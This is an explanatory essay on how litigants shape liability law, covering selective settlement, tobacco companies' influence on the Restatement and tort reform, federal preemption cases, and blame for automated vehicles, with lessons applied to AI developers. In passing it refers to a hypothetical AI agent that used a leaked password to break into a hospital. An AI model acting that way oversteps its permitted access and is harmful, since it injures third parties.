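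The paradox depends on when judges write opinions. Before trial, an employer can ask the judge to dismiss the case because the complaint describes no violation of the law, and can later ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. Winning either motion ends the case, and the judge normally explains the ruling. If the employer loses, the case continues and may settle or go to a jury, which gives a verdict without legal reasons.

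Appeals add to the imbalance. A worker whose case the judge has thrown out can appeal immediately, while an employer who loses a motion usually has to wait until the case ends, and the parties often settle before then. The worker's appeal might produce a precedent in workers' favour, but federal appeals courts upheld 72% of the decisions in Songer and colleagues' sample.

An invented example shows how much judges' opinions could differ from the overall outcomes. Suppose 100 workers sue and employers settle 50 of the claims early because they look strong. Judges dismiss 30 of the rest. Of the remaining 20, 15 settle and five go to trial, where three workers win. In all, 68 workers get something. But if judges write opinions in all 30 dismissals and in ten of the cases they allow to continue, three-quarters of the opinions favour employers. A judge who reads them might conclude that most claims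 under the Act are weak.

Albiston also explains how early opinions might influence later ones. Judges applying an unfamiliar statute look at how other judges have applied it, as do lawyers deciding whether to take a case. If most available opinions reject claims, lawyers may turn away workers who would have won, or advise them to settle for less.

Employers don't have to plan this, since settling strong claims just to save money produces much the same pattern. The chatbot case *Garcia* is a partial exception, because the claimants got a written but non-binding ruling in their favour before they settled.

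A set of opinions that mostly favour employers does not show what the law would have been if every case had gone to judgment. Some of the rejected claims were presumably weak under any fair reading of the Act, and others may have failed on their own facts, leaving little for later courts to follow. Albiston's study is therefore better evidence of how selective settlement can distort precedent than of how large the distortion is.

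New rights can also have effects that never appear in court opinions. In her later book, *Institutional Inequality and the Mobilization of the Family and Medical Leave Act*, Albiston argues that rights work within institutions that often hold back change but can also create unexpected opportunities for it.

### Power outside the courtroom

The legal scholar Richard Lempert objects more broadly that success in court explains little of the power of the rich. Workplace accidents illustrate his point. In the state supreme courts, employers had a 12.7-point advantage over injured workers in traditional tort claims. Their advantage fell to 2.4 points under workers' compensation, the statutory insurance system that replaced most of those claims. Wheeler and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the old rules were biased against workers and the new system was meant to correct that. But the statutes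 also generally took away the worker's right to sue the employer for negligence. Employers could lose more of the appeals that remained and still prefer the new system because it made their costs limited and predictable, a benefit that a count of appeals doesn't measure.

The political scientist Charles Epp found that organised one-shotters also made gains, which fits Galanter's view that the ability to coordinate is a strength. The US Supreme Court's record is at least compatible with this. Between 1953 and 1988, members of minorities did better there than the businesses and local governments they faced, and poor individuals had a net advantage over state governments. But Songer and colleagues report that the researchers who produced these figures linked the results mainly to the justices' changing politics. Poor people did substantially better when the court was liberal, and businesses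 did best when it was conservative.

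## How did tobacco companies shape the law that governed them?

Lawsuits eventually forced American cigarette makers to release more than 47 million pages of internal documents (McDaniel, Intinarelli and Malone, 2008, *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*). Researchers have used these documents to trace how the companies tried to shape liability law in the courts, in legal scholarship and in state legislatures. The companies did not pay out on any lawsuit over smoking and health until 1997.

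### Four decades without a settlement

Edwin Green, who smoked Lucky Strikes, sued their maker, the American Tobacco Company, in December 1957 and died of lung cancer two months later. *Tobacco Industry Influence on the American Law Institute's Restatements of Torts* (Laposata, Barnes and Glantz, 2012) recounts that his case went through two trials and three appeals. A jury found that smoking had killed him. In 1963 the Florida Supreme Court held that a cigarette maker could be liable even if it could not have known of the danger. The company continued to contest the case, and in 1969 a federal appeals court ruled in its favour.

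A company that practised selective settlement might have paid Green's family before the Florida court could rule. The tobacco companies would not even discuss settling, with Green or anyone else. As Henderson and Twerski (2010), in *Reaching Equilibrium in Tobacco Litigation*, point out, every claim therefore had to survive a trial and an appeal before the claimant or the lawyer saw any money. (A law firm that represents tobacco companies helped to fund their article.)

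The companies refused to settle with any claimant, so they gave up control over which cases set precedent. But settling would have been expensive because there were so many potential claimants. Smoking killed about 443,000 Americans a year in the early 2000s. At $50,000 a death, settlements would have cost $22 billion a year, and each payment would have encouraged more claims. The companies' threat to fight every case also stayed believable because there was no last case in sight.

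Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954. An industry defence lawyer estimated that claimants dropped 100 to 150 of the early suits. Only 10 or 15 reached a verdict or ruling, and the industry won them all, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The second wave of tobacco litigation*, a reporter's account from the 1980s. After a long lull, smokers filed another 175 to 200 suits between 1983 and 1991. In the best known, a jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, but an appeals court reversed the award, according to Nolo's *Tobacco and Cigarette Litigation*. In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled in the same case that federal labelling law blocked claims that the companies had failed to warn smokers adequately after 1969. The ruling left room for fraud claims, which were hard to prove at the time.

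Money explains part of this record. Many of the smokers' lawyers worked alone or in small firms and did not coordinate with each other, according to the encyclopedia entry *Tobacco Litigation Trials*. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) concluded in *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* (2014) that the companies deliberately made suits expensive to deter others from suing. But smokers also had weak cases. They had to prove that cigarettes had caused their particular cancer, and the companies could argue that the smokers had known the risk and accepted it. Richer claimants might have lost many of the same trials. The refusal to settle probably had its largest effect on people who never sued, since there were only some 300 suits in 35 years, a tiny number compared with the deaths from smoking.

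### The "good tobacco" exemption

American Tobacco won Green's case partly because of an official comment in the American Law Institute's second Restatement of Torts, a reference book. Section 402A, published in 1965, set out strict liability for defective products that were "unreasonably dangerous". Under the comment, a product met that test only if it was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. "Good tobacco" did not meet it merely because smoking might be harmful, but tobacco "containing something like marijuana" might.

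Laposata and colleagues used the tobacco industry's papers to trace how the "good tobacco" example got into the Restatement. A 2014 court brief by the American Association for Justice, an organisation of plaintiffs' lawyers, gives their chronology. Drafts from 1958 and 1960 appeared to make tobacco sellers strictly liable. At the law institute's annual meeting in May 1961, a member remarked that tobacco would come within the section, and nobody disagreed. Tobacco lawyers then began writing to each other about the possible effect on their "cigarette-cancer suits". On September 28 the legal committee of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, judged the draft unacceptable and appointed a subcommittee. In the week of December 7 the subcommittee met William Prosser, the law professor in charge of the Restatement, and proposed changes. The example first appeared in a draft of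 March 1, 1962, and the law institute's members approved it without discussing its origin.

In *Lobbying and the Restatement of Torts* (2013), Keith Hylton calls this evidence "largely circumstantial". He argues that Prosser was exceptionally careful about legal accuracy, that many people lobby Restatement drafters, and that by the mid-1960s consumers knew enough about smoking for cigarettes to pass the test in the comment. This last argument is weaker than it looks because the exemption was in the draft two years before the Surgeon General's report on smoking and four years before the first warning labels.

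A better reason for doubt is that Prosser had already stated the principle behind the exemption at the May 1961 meeting, months before he met the subcommittee. He suggested making clear that "something must be wrong with the product itself". So the principle was probably his own, while the explicit mention of tobacco may well have come from the industry. The papers prove that the companies had private access to him and used it, but not that he would have written something different otherwise. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report*, a study of a different body that draws on the same archive, acknowledges that written records alone cannot establish cause and effect.

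The American Law Institute's leaders defended its procedures but did not dispute the chronology in detail. According to Blackstone Today's *ALI responds to criticism by Center for Tobacco Control* (2013), they cited a rule that members "leave our clients at the door" and said that all significant points of view should get a hearing. The blog's author, a member of the institute and former plaintiffs' lawyer, thought this inadequate because nothing required him to disclose whom he had represented. The researchers wanted disclosure rules like those of the National Academies of Sciences. Hylton agrees with the researchers that Restatements are much more vulnerable to lobbying than courts are, but he proposes that judges treat them with more scepticism.

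Many judges read the comment narrowly. Laposata and colleagues credit the Restatement in part for the industry's unbroken record until 1997, and a federal court in Minnesota cited the comment in 1990 when it rejected a smoker's design claim. But in 2000 a federal judge in Rhode Island knew of no case dismissed solely because of the comment's wording. Other courts held that "good tobacco" did not cover cigarettes with additives or manipulated nicotine.

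The institute removed the exemption from its next Restatement of product liability law in 1997. Its drafters, Henderson and Twerski, had earlier consulted for the tobacco industry, according to Blackstone Today's *Tobacco Research Center replies to ALI on industry influence* (2013). Their version generally requires claimants to show a reasonable alternative design. Laposata and colleagues consider the new rules nearly insurmountable in tobacco cases. That seems too strong, because lawyers later used the alternative-design test successfully against Philip Morris by showing that the company had manipulated nicotine levels.

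### Paying for tort reform

Around 1989 the tobacco companies began the Tort Reform Project, their name for a joint campaign for statutes limiting when injured people can sue and how much they can recover. Courts must follow a valid statute, though they can ignore a Restatement. *Big Tobacco's Covert Role in "Tort Reform"*, by the Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group that opposes such laws, traces the project through the companies' budgets and memos. Five companies shared most of the cost, with R.J. Reynolds committed to 35% and Lorillard to 10%. By 1995 the project was spending about $15 million a year.

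Much of the money went to groups with no visible connection to cigarettes. The American Tort Reform Association received nearly $3 million by October 1995, and the companies set aside another $100,000 for ten Texas groups called Citizens Against Lawsuit Abuse. Keith Teel, a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling, warned the companies in January 1995 that the media campaign "must not be linked to the tobacco industry". A lawyer from the same firm had chaired the committee that sent the subcommittee to Prosser. It is hard to say how many votes this money changed, because many other businesses wanted the same laws.

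California passed an unusually explicit immunity in 1987. The statute barred product liability suits over common consumer products that ordinary people know to be unsafe. It listed sugar, castor oil, alcohol, tobacco and butter as examples and cited the comment in the 1965 Restatement, where tobacco lawyers had probably helped to add the tobacco example. The companies were still defending the statute in 1995, according to a Lorillard document. The legislature withdrew the protection from tobacco companies from January 1998, but the state's Supreme Court held in 2002 that they kept their immunity for what they had done during the ten years it was in force. In 1999 a California jury awarded a smoker $1.5 million in compensation and $50 million in punitive damages, which courts later cut to $9 million.

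In Louisiana, tobacco companies helped to undo a court ruling through legislation. The state's Supreme Court had held in 1986 that a manufacturer could be liable for an inherently dangerous product even if it had not known of the danger. *How Big Tobacco worked behind the scenes in Louisiana for “tort reform”* (Glantz, 2021) summarises a study by Glantz and Tanner Wakefield of how the industry worked through allies to get a law limiting such liability in 1988. The law required claimants who challenged a product's design to show that a safer design existed. In 1994 a federal court rejected a smoker's claim against R.J. Reynolds for failing to show this.

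In 1992 the industry took over a Louisiana tort reform coalition to defend the 1988 law and seek another that would end liability for inherently dangerous products. It kept the first law but failed to get the second after its role became public. Wakefield and Glantz think exposing such campaigns is a useful defence against them. But they also report that the state's government had already become more hostile to tort reform, which may explain the failure too. It is also hard to tell how much the tobacco companies influenced the 1988 law. Legislatures in New Jersey and Maryland overturned similar rulings about a swimming pool and a handgun, so other industries had reasons to want these statutes too.

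In 1979 the tobacco companies' international committee also set up a working party to find ways of changing a draft European directive on product liability, but it disbanded the group within the year.

### Why the protection broke

In the mid-1990s journalists and members of Congress obtained internal tobacco company papers, which suggested that the companies had hidden what they knew about cancer and addiction. The papers gave claimants evidence of fraud, a claim the Supreme Court had left open in 1992. They also weakened the argument that smokers had only themselves to blame, because an addicted smoker who had believed the companies' denials had not made much of a free choice.

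Claimants' lawyers also became better organised. More than 50 firms joined to bring a class action for every addicted smoker in the country. An appeals court rejected it in 1996, and the firms then filed similar suits in nearly half the states. Most of these also failed, but one in Louisiana eventually won over $240 million for programmes to help smokers quit, despite the 1988 law. The companies first paid out in a case where they could not blame the victims, brought by about 60,000 non-smoking flight attendants over smoke in aircraft cabins. In October 1997, partway through the trial, the companies agreed to provide $300 million for a medical research foundation and $49 million for the lawyers.

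The most expensive suits came from states seeking to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Unlike individual smokers, a state had not chosen to smoke, and it could afford a long case. Many states instead hired private lawyers who covered the expenses and bore the loss if the suit failed, as the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco* describes. States could also change the law. Florida passed a statute that removed some of the companies' usual defences, and Levy's *Tobacco Medicaid Litigation* (1997) attacked the statute as a money grab. By June 1997, 39 states had sued.

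The companies first sought limits on lawsuits from Congress. Under a deal they reached with the states in June 1997, they would have accepted federal regulation and penalties of up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall enough. In return, they wanted an end to class actions and to punitive damages for past conduct. Congress did not pass the resulting bill. The companies settled separately with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota for $36.8 billion in total, and in November 1998 they signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states for an estimated $206 billion over 25 years.

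No court had decided whether the states' claims were valid, and Henderson and Twerski think they would have been open to considerable legal debate. Courts threw out nearly all the similar claims by unions and private insurers, reasoning that the plaintiffs' losses were too remote from the companies' alleged wrongdoing. The companies gave up their no-settlement policy in cases they might have won. A defendant facing dozens of states at once had reason to fear ruin, and Galanter's theory predicts that defendants will be cautious when a single loss could be that large.

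### What the settlement left in place

The agreement cost the companies about $8 billion a year, roughly 550 times the annual budget of the Tort Reform Project. With the four earlier settlements, spread over the same period, the total comes to roughly $22,000 for each American who died from smoking. Some economists regard the agreement as a privately negotiated tax on cigarettes. It limited marketing to young people but left out the federal regulation and penalties in the failed bill.

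Individual smokers could still sue, and they began to win. Douglas, Davis and Beasley (2006), in *Epidemiology of the Third Wave of Tobacco Litigation in the United States*, found that claimants won 31 of the 75 cases that went to a verdict between 1995 and 2005, but only seven of those winners had received any money. The first was Grady Carter, who won $750,000 in 1996 and was paid in 2001, according to HHS's *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries*. Judges also cut most of the large awards. Of 13 punitive damages awards that HHS lists, five ended at zero, and a California award fell from $28 billion to $13.8 million.

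Florida was the most expensive state for the industry. Its Supreme Court threw out a $145 billion class award in 2006 but let former members of the class rely on the jury's findings, so they did not have to prove again that cigarettes were addictive or that the companies had hidden the dangers. About 8,000 of them sued, and claimants won 71 of the first 105 trials. This nearly reversed the companies' old advantage, because thousands of claimants could now use the findings from a single trial.

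Elsewhere the older rules largely held. Courts rejected nearly all personal-injury class actions. In a federal racketeering case, a judge found in 2006 that the companies had committed fraud for decades, but an appeals court had already barred the government from taking their past profits. Henderson and Twerski predicted that tobacco litigation would settle into a small, steady stream of claims. In *Tobacco Litigation, E-Cigarettes, and the Cigarette Endgame*, Berman argues that judges bent legal doctrine to protect the industry, partly because they did not think courts should put it out of business.

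### How far AI developers resemble tobacco companies

Like the tobacco companies in 1961, AI developers are few enough to share the cost of influencing law that is still forming. The American Law Institute is working on AI, and a sentence or two in its text could again matter for decades. Companies of their size could easily afford to lobby through allies. But states have already begun to sue OpenAI, so developers could also face the kind of state lawsuits that ended the tobacco companies' winning streak.

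Tobacco companies' most successful defence, that smokers chose to smoke, would help AI developers much less. The hospital in the earlier example never chose to use the flower shop's agent, so it is closer to the flight attendants, who breathed other people's smoke. Causation may also be easier to show, because a break-in happens within hours and leaves logs, while a cancer appears after decades and can have other causes. A rule that claimants must prove a safer design was possible would also protect AI developers less than tobacco companies, because developers can change a model's safeguards without destroying the product.

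Refusing every settlement also looks like a poor strategy for AI companies, and the defendants in *Garcia* have already settled. Cigarettes injured huge numbers of people in similar ways, so a reputation for never paying saved tobacco companies money on each potential claim. Injuries from AI are likely to be more varied, and some of the victims will be companies with good lawyers. That gives AI developers more reason to decide case by case whether to settle.

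AI developers have also warned publicly about the dangers of their models, which makes a tobacco-style fraud claim harder to bring but helps a claimant prove that the harm was foreseeable. If developers' internal records contradict those warnings, those records may not stay secret for 30 years, because claimants in the first AI suits know from the tobacco cases how valuable such documents can be.

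## How did carmakers and drug makers use federal regulation to block lawsuits?

Makers of cars, medicines, medical devices and pesticides have all argued that federal law preempts, or overrides, the state law under which they were sued. The same defence blocked some of the claims in Rose Cipollone's tobacco case. A company that shows that a claim conflicts with a federal rule can defeat it without showing that its product was safe.

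### Express and implied preemption

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes two main kinds of preemption. Preemption is express when the text of a federal statute bars states from imposing certain requirements. Courts must then decide whether a lawsuit imposes such a requirement. They have often held that it does, because having to pay damages for leaving out a warning pushes a company to add it.

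Under implied preemption, federal law can block a lawsuit without a clause that says so. One form applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state law. The Department of Justice's 1999 Supreme Court brief in *Geier v. American Honda* uses windscreens as an example. A federal standard requires them to stay in place in a crash to keep people inside the car. If a jury could call a windscreen defective because it stayed in place and a passenger hit it, no carmaker could satisfy both the jury and the standard. The other form, obstacle preemption, applies when a company could obey both laws but doing so would defeat the purpose of the federal one. Judges have more discretion here because they have to decide what that purpose was.

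Most federal safety standards are minimums, which do not normally block lawsuits because a company can obey them and still do more. For example, the federal brake standard did not require anti-lock brakes in every vehicle, but the government accepted that an injured person could argue that a vehicle without them was defective. To block a lawsuit with a minimum standard, a company has to show that the regulator had a positive reason for not requiring more, and that jury verdicts would undermine that purpose.

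### Airbags and seat belts

In January 1992 Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree. Geier was wearing a seat belt but was seriously injured, and the family argued that the car was defective because it had no driver's airbag.

Two clauses of the federal car safety statute of 1966 seemed to conflict. One barred states from setting a safety standard that differed from a federal standard on the same aspect of performance. The other, a savings clause (one that preserves some state law), provided that complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the law judges make. Carmakers relied on the first clause to argue that no suit could require more than the federal standard. The Geiers relied on the second to argue that every suit could go ahead. The Department of Justice supported Honda but rejected both arguments. The Supreme Court took a similar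 position in 2000, holding that the savings clause kept tort claims outside the express ban but did not rule out implied preemption.

Honda then won, by five votes to four, because of the history of a 1984 federal rule. The rule required carmakers to start fitting restraints that work without any action by the occupant, beginning with 10% of 1987 models, and let them choose between airbags, automatic seat belts and other devices. The Secretary of Transportation had considered and rejected requiring airbags in every car, because people who distrusted airbags might disable them or not pay to replace them after a crash, and airbags might injure children in small cars. A mixture of devices would also show which worked best. If juries could have made carmakers pay for leaving out airbags, the companies would probably have put them in all their cars, eliminating the mixture the Secretary wanted.

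The second case began with a 2002 collision that killed Thanh Williamson, who was sitting in an aisle seat of a 1993 Mazda minivan with only a lap belt. Williamson's husband and daughter, who had lap-and-shoulder belts, survived. The federal rule had allowed either type of belt in the aisle seat, and the California courts dismissed the family's design claim. They followed other courts that had extended the airbag ruling to seat belts, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioners*. In their *Supplemental Brief for Respondents* (2010), Mazda's lawyers noted that even the government, which sided with the family, conceded that the lower courts were "in complete agreement".

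In 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously revived the family's claim. SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* gives two reasons for the different result. First, giving carmakers a choice had been a significant objective of the airbag rule, whereas the regulator had left shoulder belts optional mainly because of their cost. Second, the government, whose view carried weight with the Court both times, had supported Honda but opposed Mazda. The first reason matters more for other industries because almost every safety standard leaves some options open. If an option were enough to block a lawsuit, most minimum standards would become maximums.

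Carmakers still gained from the broader reading, which they could use for up to 11 years to defeat seat-belt claims that the Supreme Court would later have allowed. Public Justice's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc* says that many courts had misused the airbag ruling. Public Justice, which works for claimants, had handled the Geier case and filed a brief for the Williamsons. DRI, an association of defence lawyers, filed one for Mazda. Both sides therefore had support from organisations regularly involved in such litigation, although each family had only its own case.

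### Devices that a regulator had approved

Medical device makers had stronger protection under a 1976 law, which bars states from imposing safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In 1996, a Medtronic balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel during a heart procedure. The catheter had gone through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) premarket approval, a detailed review of a device's safety, effectiveness and label. Medtronic could not then change the design or label in ways that affected safety without applying to the agency again. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that this approval was a federal requirement, so a jury could not demand a different design or warning. Patients can still sue if a company violated the federal requirements.

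The FDA clears most devices without that review because they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a case about a pacemaker, the Court held that this lighter check did not block design claims. According to the Court's opinions, a full review took the FDA an average of 1,200 hours, and the lighter one took 20. In 2005 the agency approved 32 devices after full review and cleared 3,148 after the lighter one. A patient's right to sue can therefore depend on how a device reached the market, which few patients would know.

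### A drug warning and an agency's preamble

New prescription drugs also need the FDA's approval, but Congress never wrote an express preemption clause for them, so drug companies had to rely on implied preemption. The agency helped them.

When an agency publishes a rule, it adds a preamble that explains its reasons but is not part of the rule. In 2000 the FDA proposed new requirements for the layout of drug labels and told the public that they would not displace state law, so states and patients' groups had no reason to object. But in the preamble to the final rule, in January 2006, the FDA declared that its approval of a label blocked many lawsuits over warnings. The road safety agency made a similar statement in 2005 when it proposed a standard for the strength of car roofs.

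The Supreme Court considered the FDA's preamble in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A clinic treating Diana Levine, a musician, for a migraine had injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. Some of the drug probably entered an artery, and she lost a forearm to gangrene. A Vermont jury found that Wyeth should have warned more strongly against that method of injection, and her award came to about $6.7 million.

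Wyeth argued that it could not have changed a label the FDA had approved. The Court disagreed, by six votes to three, because an FDA regulation let brand-name companies strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards. Wyeth would have needed clear evidence that the agency would have rejected the stronger warning. The Court called the views on state law in the FDA's preamble "inherently suspect" because of the way the agency had announced them. The FDA had also reversed its long-standing position without a proper explanation. In the airbag case, by contrast, the government had held the same position for years, and its reasons were in the original record of the rule.

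Two months later, President Obama told agencies to stop claiming preemption in a rule's preamble unless the rule itself included a preemption provision and the law justified it. The road safety agency had already dropped its preemption claim from its final rule on car roofs.

### The same drug with different liability

Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy both developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe movement disorder, after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach medicine. They sued the manufacturers, arguing that the label should have warned more clearly of this risk. Federal law let the brand-name maker strengthen its warning on its own but required a generic maker's label to match the brand's. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court therefore held, by five votes to four, that federal law barred claims against generic makers for inadequate warnings. The companies could have asked the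 FDA to change both labels, but the majority thought the possibility that the agency would agree was not enough to let the claims proceed.

The majority acknowledged that its distinction would make little sense to the two women. Their doctors had prescribed the brand-name drug, Reglan, and their pharmacists had supplied the generic version, as state law allowed. If the women had received Reglan, they could have sued its maker. In 2013 the Court also rejected a claim that a generic drug's design was defective. The maker could not lawfully change the drug's composition, and the Court rejected the argument that the maker could have avoided liability by taking the drug off the market.

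Generic drugs already made up about three-quarters of American prescriptions in 2011. A few state courts have let people injured by a generic drug sue the brand-name company because it wrote the label, but most have refused. In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers update their own warnings, which would probably have exposed them to lawsuits again. The generic industry opposed the change, and the agency withdrew the proposal in 2018.

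### Michigan's immunity for approved drugs

In 1995 Michigan's legislature gave drug companies a protection from lawsuits that federal law had not. Starting in 1996, a drug was not defective under state law if the FDA had approved it and the company had complied with that approval. No other state went so far. The law did not protect companies that bribed an official or withheld information that would have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval.

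The second exception was almost useless in Michigan's federal courts. In 2004 a federal appeals court held that policing fraud on the FDA was the federal government's job, so claimants could use the exception only if the agency itself had found fraud. Another federal appeals court disagreed in 2006, and the Supreme Court split four to four in 2008, which left both rulings in place.

Merck, which had vowed to fight every case over its painkiller Vioxx, agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the claims, but patients in Michigan generally had no claim because of the state's immunity statute. The state's attorney general then sued Merck to recover public money spent on the drug, the kind of claim states had used to end the tobacco companies' run of wins in court. A Michigan appeals court held in 2011 that the statute barred that suit too.

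Democrats won control of the legislature in 2022, and Michigan repealed the immunity in late 2023. The repeal took effect in February 2024, almost 28 years after the immunity began.

### Roundup and the new rule on warnings

Pesticide makers got their most important ruling in June 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* that federal law barred John Durnell's claim over the weedkiller Roundup. Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. A Missouri jury had awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning.

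The pesticide statute, like the device statute, forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first approved Roundup's label in 1974 and has repeatedly concluded that its active ingredient, glyphosate, is unlikely to cause cancer. The majority reasoned that Monsanto had to use the approved label until the agency approved or required a change, so a jury could not require a different one. If new evidence appears, Monsanto has to report it, and anyone can petition the agency to act.

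Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, objected that the federal statute forbids selling a pesticide without the necessary warnings, so Missouri's jury had enforced the same duty. The statute also provides that registration is no defence to an offence under it. As an example, Jackson noted that in 1999 the EPA approved a Roundup label with no warning that the product could leak, then soon afterwards fined Monsanto over the omission. The majority replied that the provision on registration applies to enforcement by the agency, not to lawsuits under state law.

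The ruling blocked thousands of lawsuits, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with Monsanto over cancer warning* (2026). The law firm Dechert expects the Court's reasoning to reach over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, which have similar preemption clauses. The ruling should matter less for prescription drugs, because the Court relied on an express clause and did not consider implied preemption. It also leaves room for warning claims about matters the agency did not review. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court did not bar farmers' claims that a pesticide had stunted their crops. The majority in Durnell's case attributed that result to the EPA's decision not to review whether the product worked.

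Monsanto had pursued this rule for years. Its owner, Bayer, agreed in 2020 to pay up to $10.9 billion to settle most of the existing Roundup claims, but kept raising the preemption question in appeals courts. In one appeal, brought by a Roundup user named John Carson, lawyers for other claimants accused Monsanto of paying Carson to keep the case going so that it could get a ruling. If so, Monsanto was clearly playing for rules, but the court ruled against it. Monsanto also lost in most other courts before a federal appeals court in Philadelphia agreed with it in 2024. The Supreme Court then stepped in to resolve the conflict between the courts. Bayer had meanwhile lobbied for legislation, and Georgia and North Dakota passed laws protecting pesticide makers in 2025.

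### Industry strategy or official opinion?

The table shows who won the eight main cases and which side the federal government supported.

| Case | Product | What the regulator had decided | Government's side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lohr (1996) | Pacemaker | Equivalent to an older device | Patient | Patient |
| Geier (2000) | Car without an airbag | A mix of restraints was best | Maker | Maker |
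| Bates (2005) | Pesticide that stunted crops | Did not review effectiveness | Maker | Farmers |
| Riegel (2008) | Heart catheter | Approved this device and label | Maker | Maker |
| Wyeth (2009) | Brand-name drug | Approved it, but maker could add warnings | Maker | Patient |
| Williamson (2011) | Lap belt | Either type of belt was acceptable | Family | Family |
| Mensing (2011) | Generic drug | Label had to copy the brand's | Patients | Makers |
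| Durnell (2026) | Weedkiller | Approved the label without a cancer warning | Maker | Maker |

Manufacturers won four of the eight cases, so persistence and good lawyers did not guarantee success. The side the government supported won five. Government support helped, but the FDA's preamble and Mensing's claim failed despite it.

The justices did not vote consistently for or against business. Justice Breyer, a Democratic appointee, wrote the opinions for Honda and for the Williamsons against Mazda. Justice Thomas wrote the opinion that protected generic drug makers, but he voted against Wyeth and Mazda because he thinks obstacle preemption lets judges guess at Congress's purposes. *A Study in Judicial Sleight of Hand* (Raeker-Jordan, 2003) argues that the airbag ruling appeared to change preemption doctrine significantly. If so, the justices rejected the carmakers' broader argument but then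 ruled for Honda by changing the doctrine.

Companies probably had more influence earlier, when agencies were writing the regulations that courts later interpreted. The Supreme Court said in 1983 that the car industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". The 1984 rule that protected Honda was a compromise that followed this long fight, although the Transportation Secretary may have sincerely believed the safety reasons given for it. Daniel Troy, a lawyer whose former clients included Pfizer, became the FDA's chief counsel in 2001. The next year the agency filed a brief supporting Pfizer in a suit over a suicide. That looks like influence through appointments, but the administration Troy served already favoured limits on lawsuits, so the agency might have changed its position anyway.

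### What an AI developer would need

Manufacturers have been protected most reliably when a regulator had reviewed the product itself and they could not change it without permission. The FDA had also approved the drug that injured Levine, but that review alone did not block her lawsuit. Honda won without such a review, but few companies can expect to do the same after the Williamson ruling.

If a federal agency required every AI agent to keep a log of its actions, a developer that complied would be in Mazda's position, and the hospital could still argue that a safe agent would have asked before using a leaked password. Congress could instead copy the device statute and have an agency test each model, approve its safeguards and forbid changes without permission. The developer would then have Medtronic's defence, and the hospital could probably win only by showing that the developer had broken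 the agency's requirements.

No federal law yet requires that kind of approval for general-purpose models. AI software sold as a medical device does need the FDA's permission, but nearly all of it has come through the lighter route, which leaves most lawsuits possible.

AI developers might not like having to seek approval for changes in exchange for protection from lawsuits. Monsanto escaped liability because it was not free to alter its label, but AI companies change their models often and would want to fix a dangerous fault the same day. If the law let them add safeguards without approval, a court could treat them like Wyeth and hold them liable for not doing so. The largest developers might accept an approval requirement more readily than the others. Justice Thomas, who agreed with the result in Durnell's case, wrote separately that pesticide approval favours big incumbents because smaller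 rivals cannot afford the required studies. Congress could also block state lawsuits without creating a federal reviewer, a possibility raised by federal bills to override state AI laws.

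## Who takes the blame when a car drives itself?

A carmaker with no federal rule to rely on can still argue that the driver was at fault. That argument is harder to judge when software was steering. Such cases, which American courts have heard for several years, are the nearest precedent for AI agents that act with little supervision.

Most of the cases involve driver assistance. Tesla's Autopilot, for example, keeps the car in its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. A driverless taxi is Level 4, which means it needs no driver within a set area or under set conditions.

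### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person closest to an automated system can similarly protect the technology, by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, and other readings suggested there was too much, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. In another example, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports concentrated on the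 pilots, although Airbus knew about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the part. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so by that standard only the humans had failed. Yet research on automation has found that people pay less attention and lose their skills when a machine does most of the work.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and the car's built-in emergency braking was switched off in self-driving mode. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

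Elish's evidence is a handful of well-known accidents and the press coverage of them, so it can't show how common the pattern is. She also offers a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s, whose maker got the blame for fatal overdoses. She states that she studied perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The difference matters because injured people want a defendant who can pay. Uber settled with the victim's family, although its safety driver was the one convicted of a crime.

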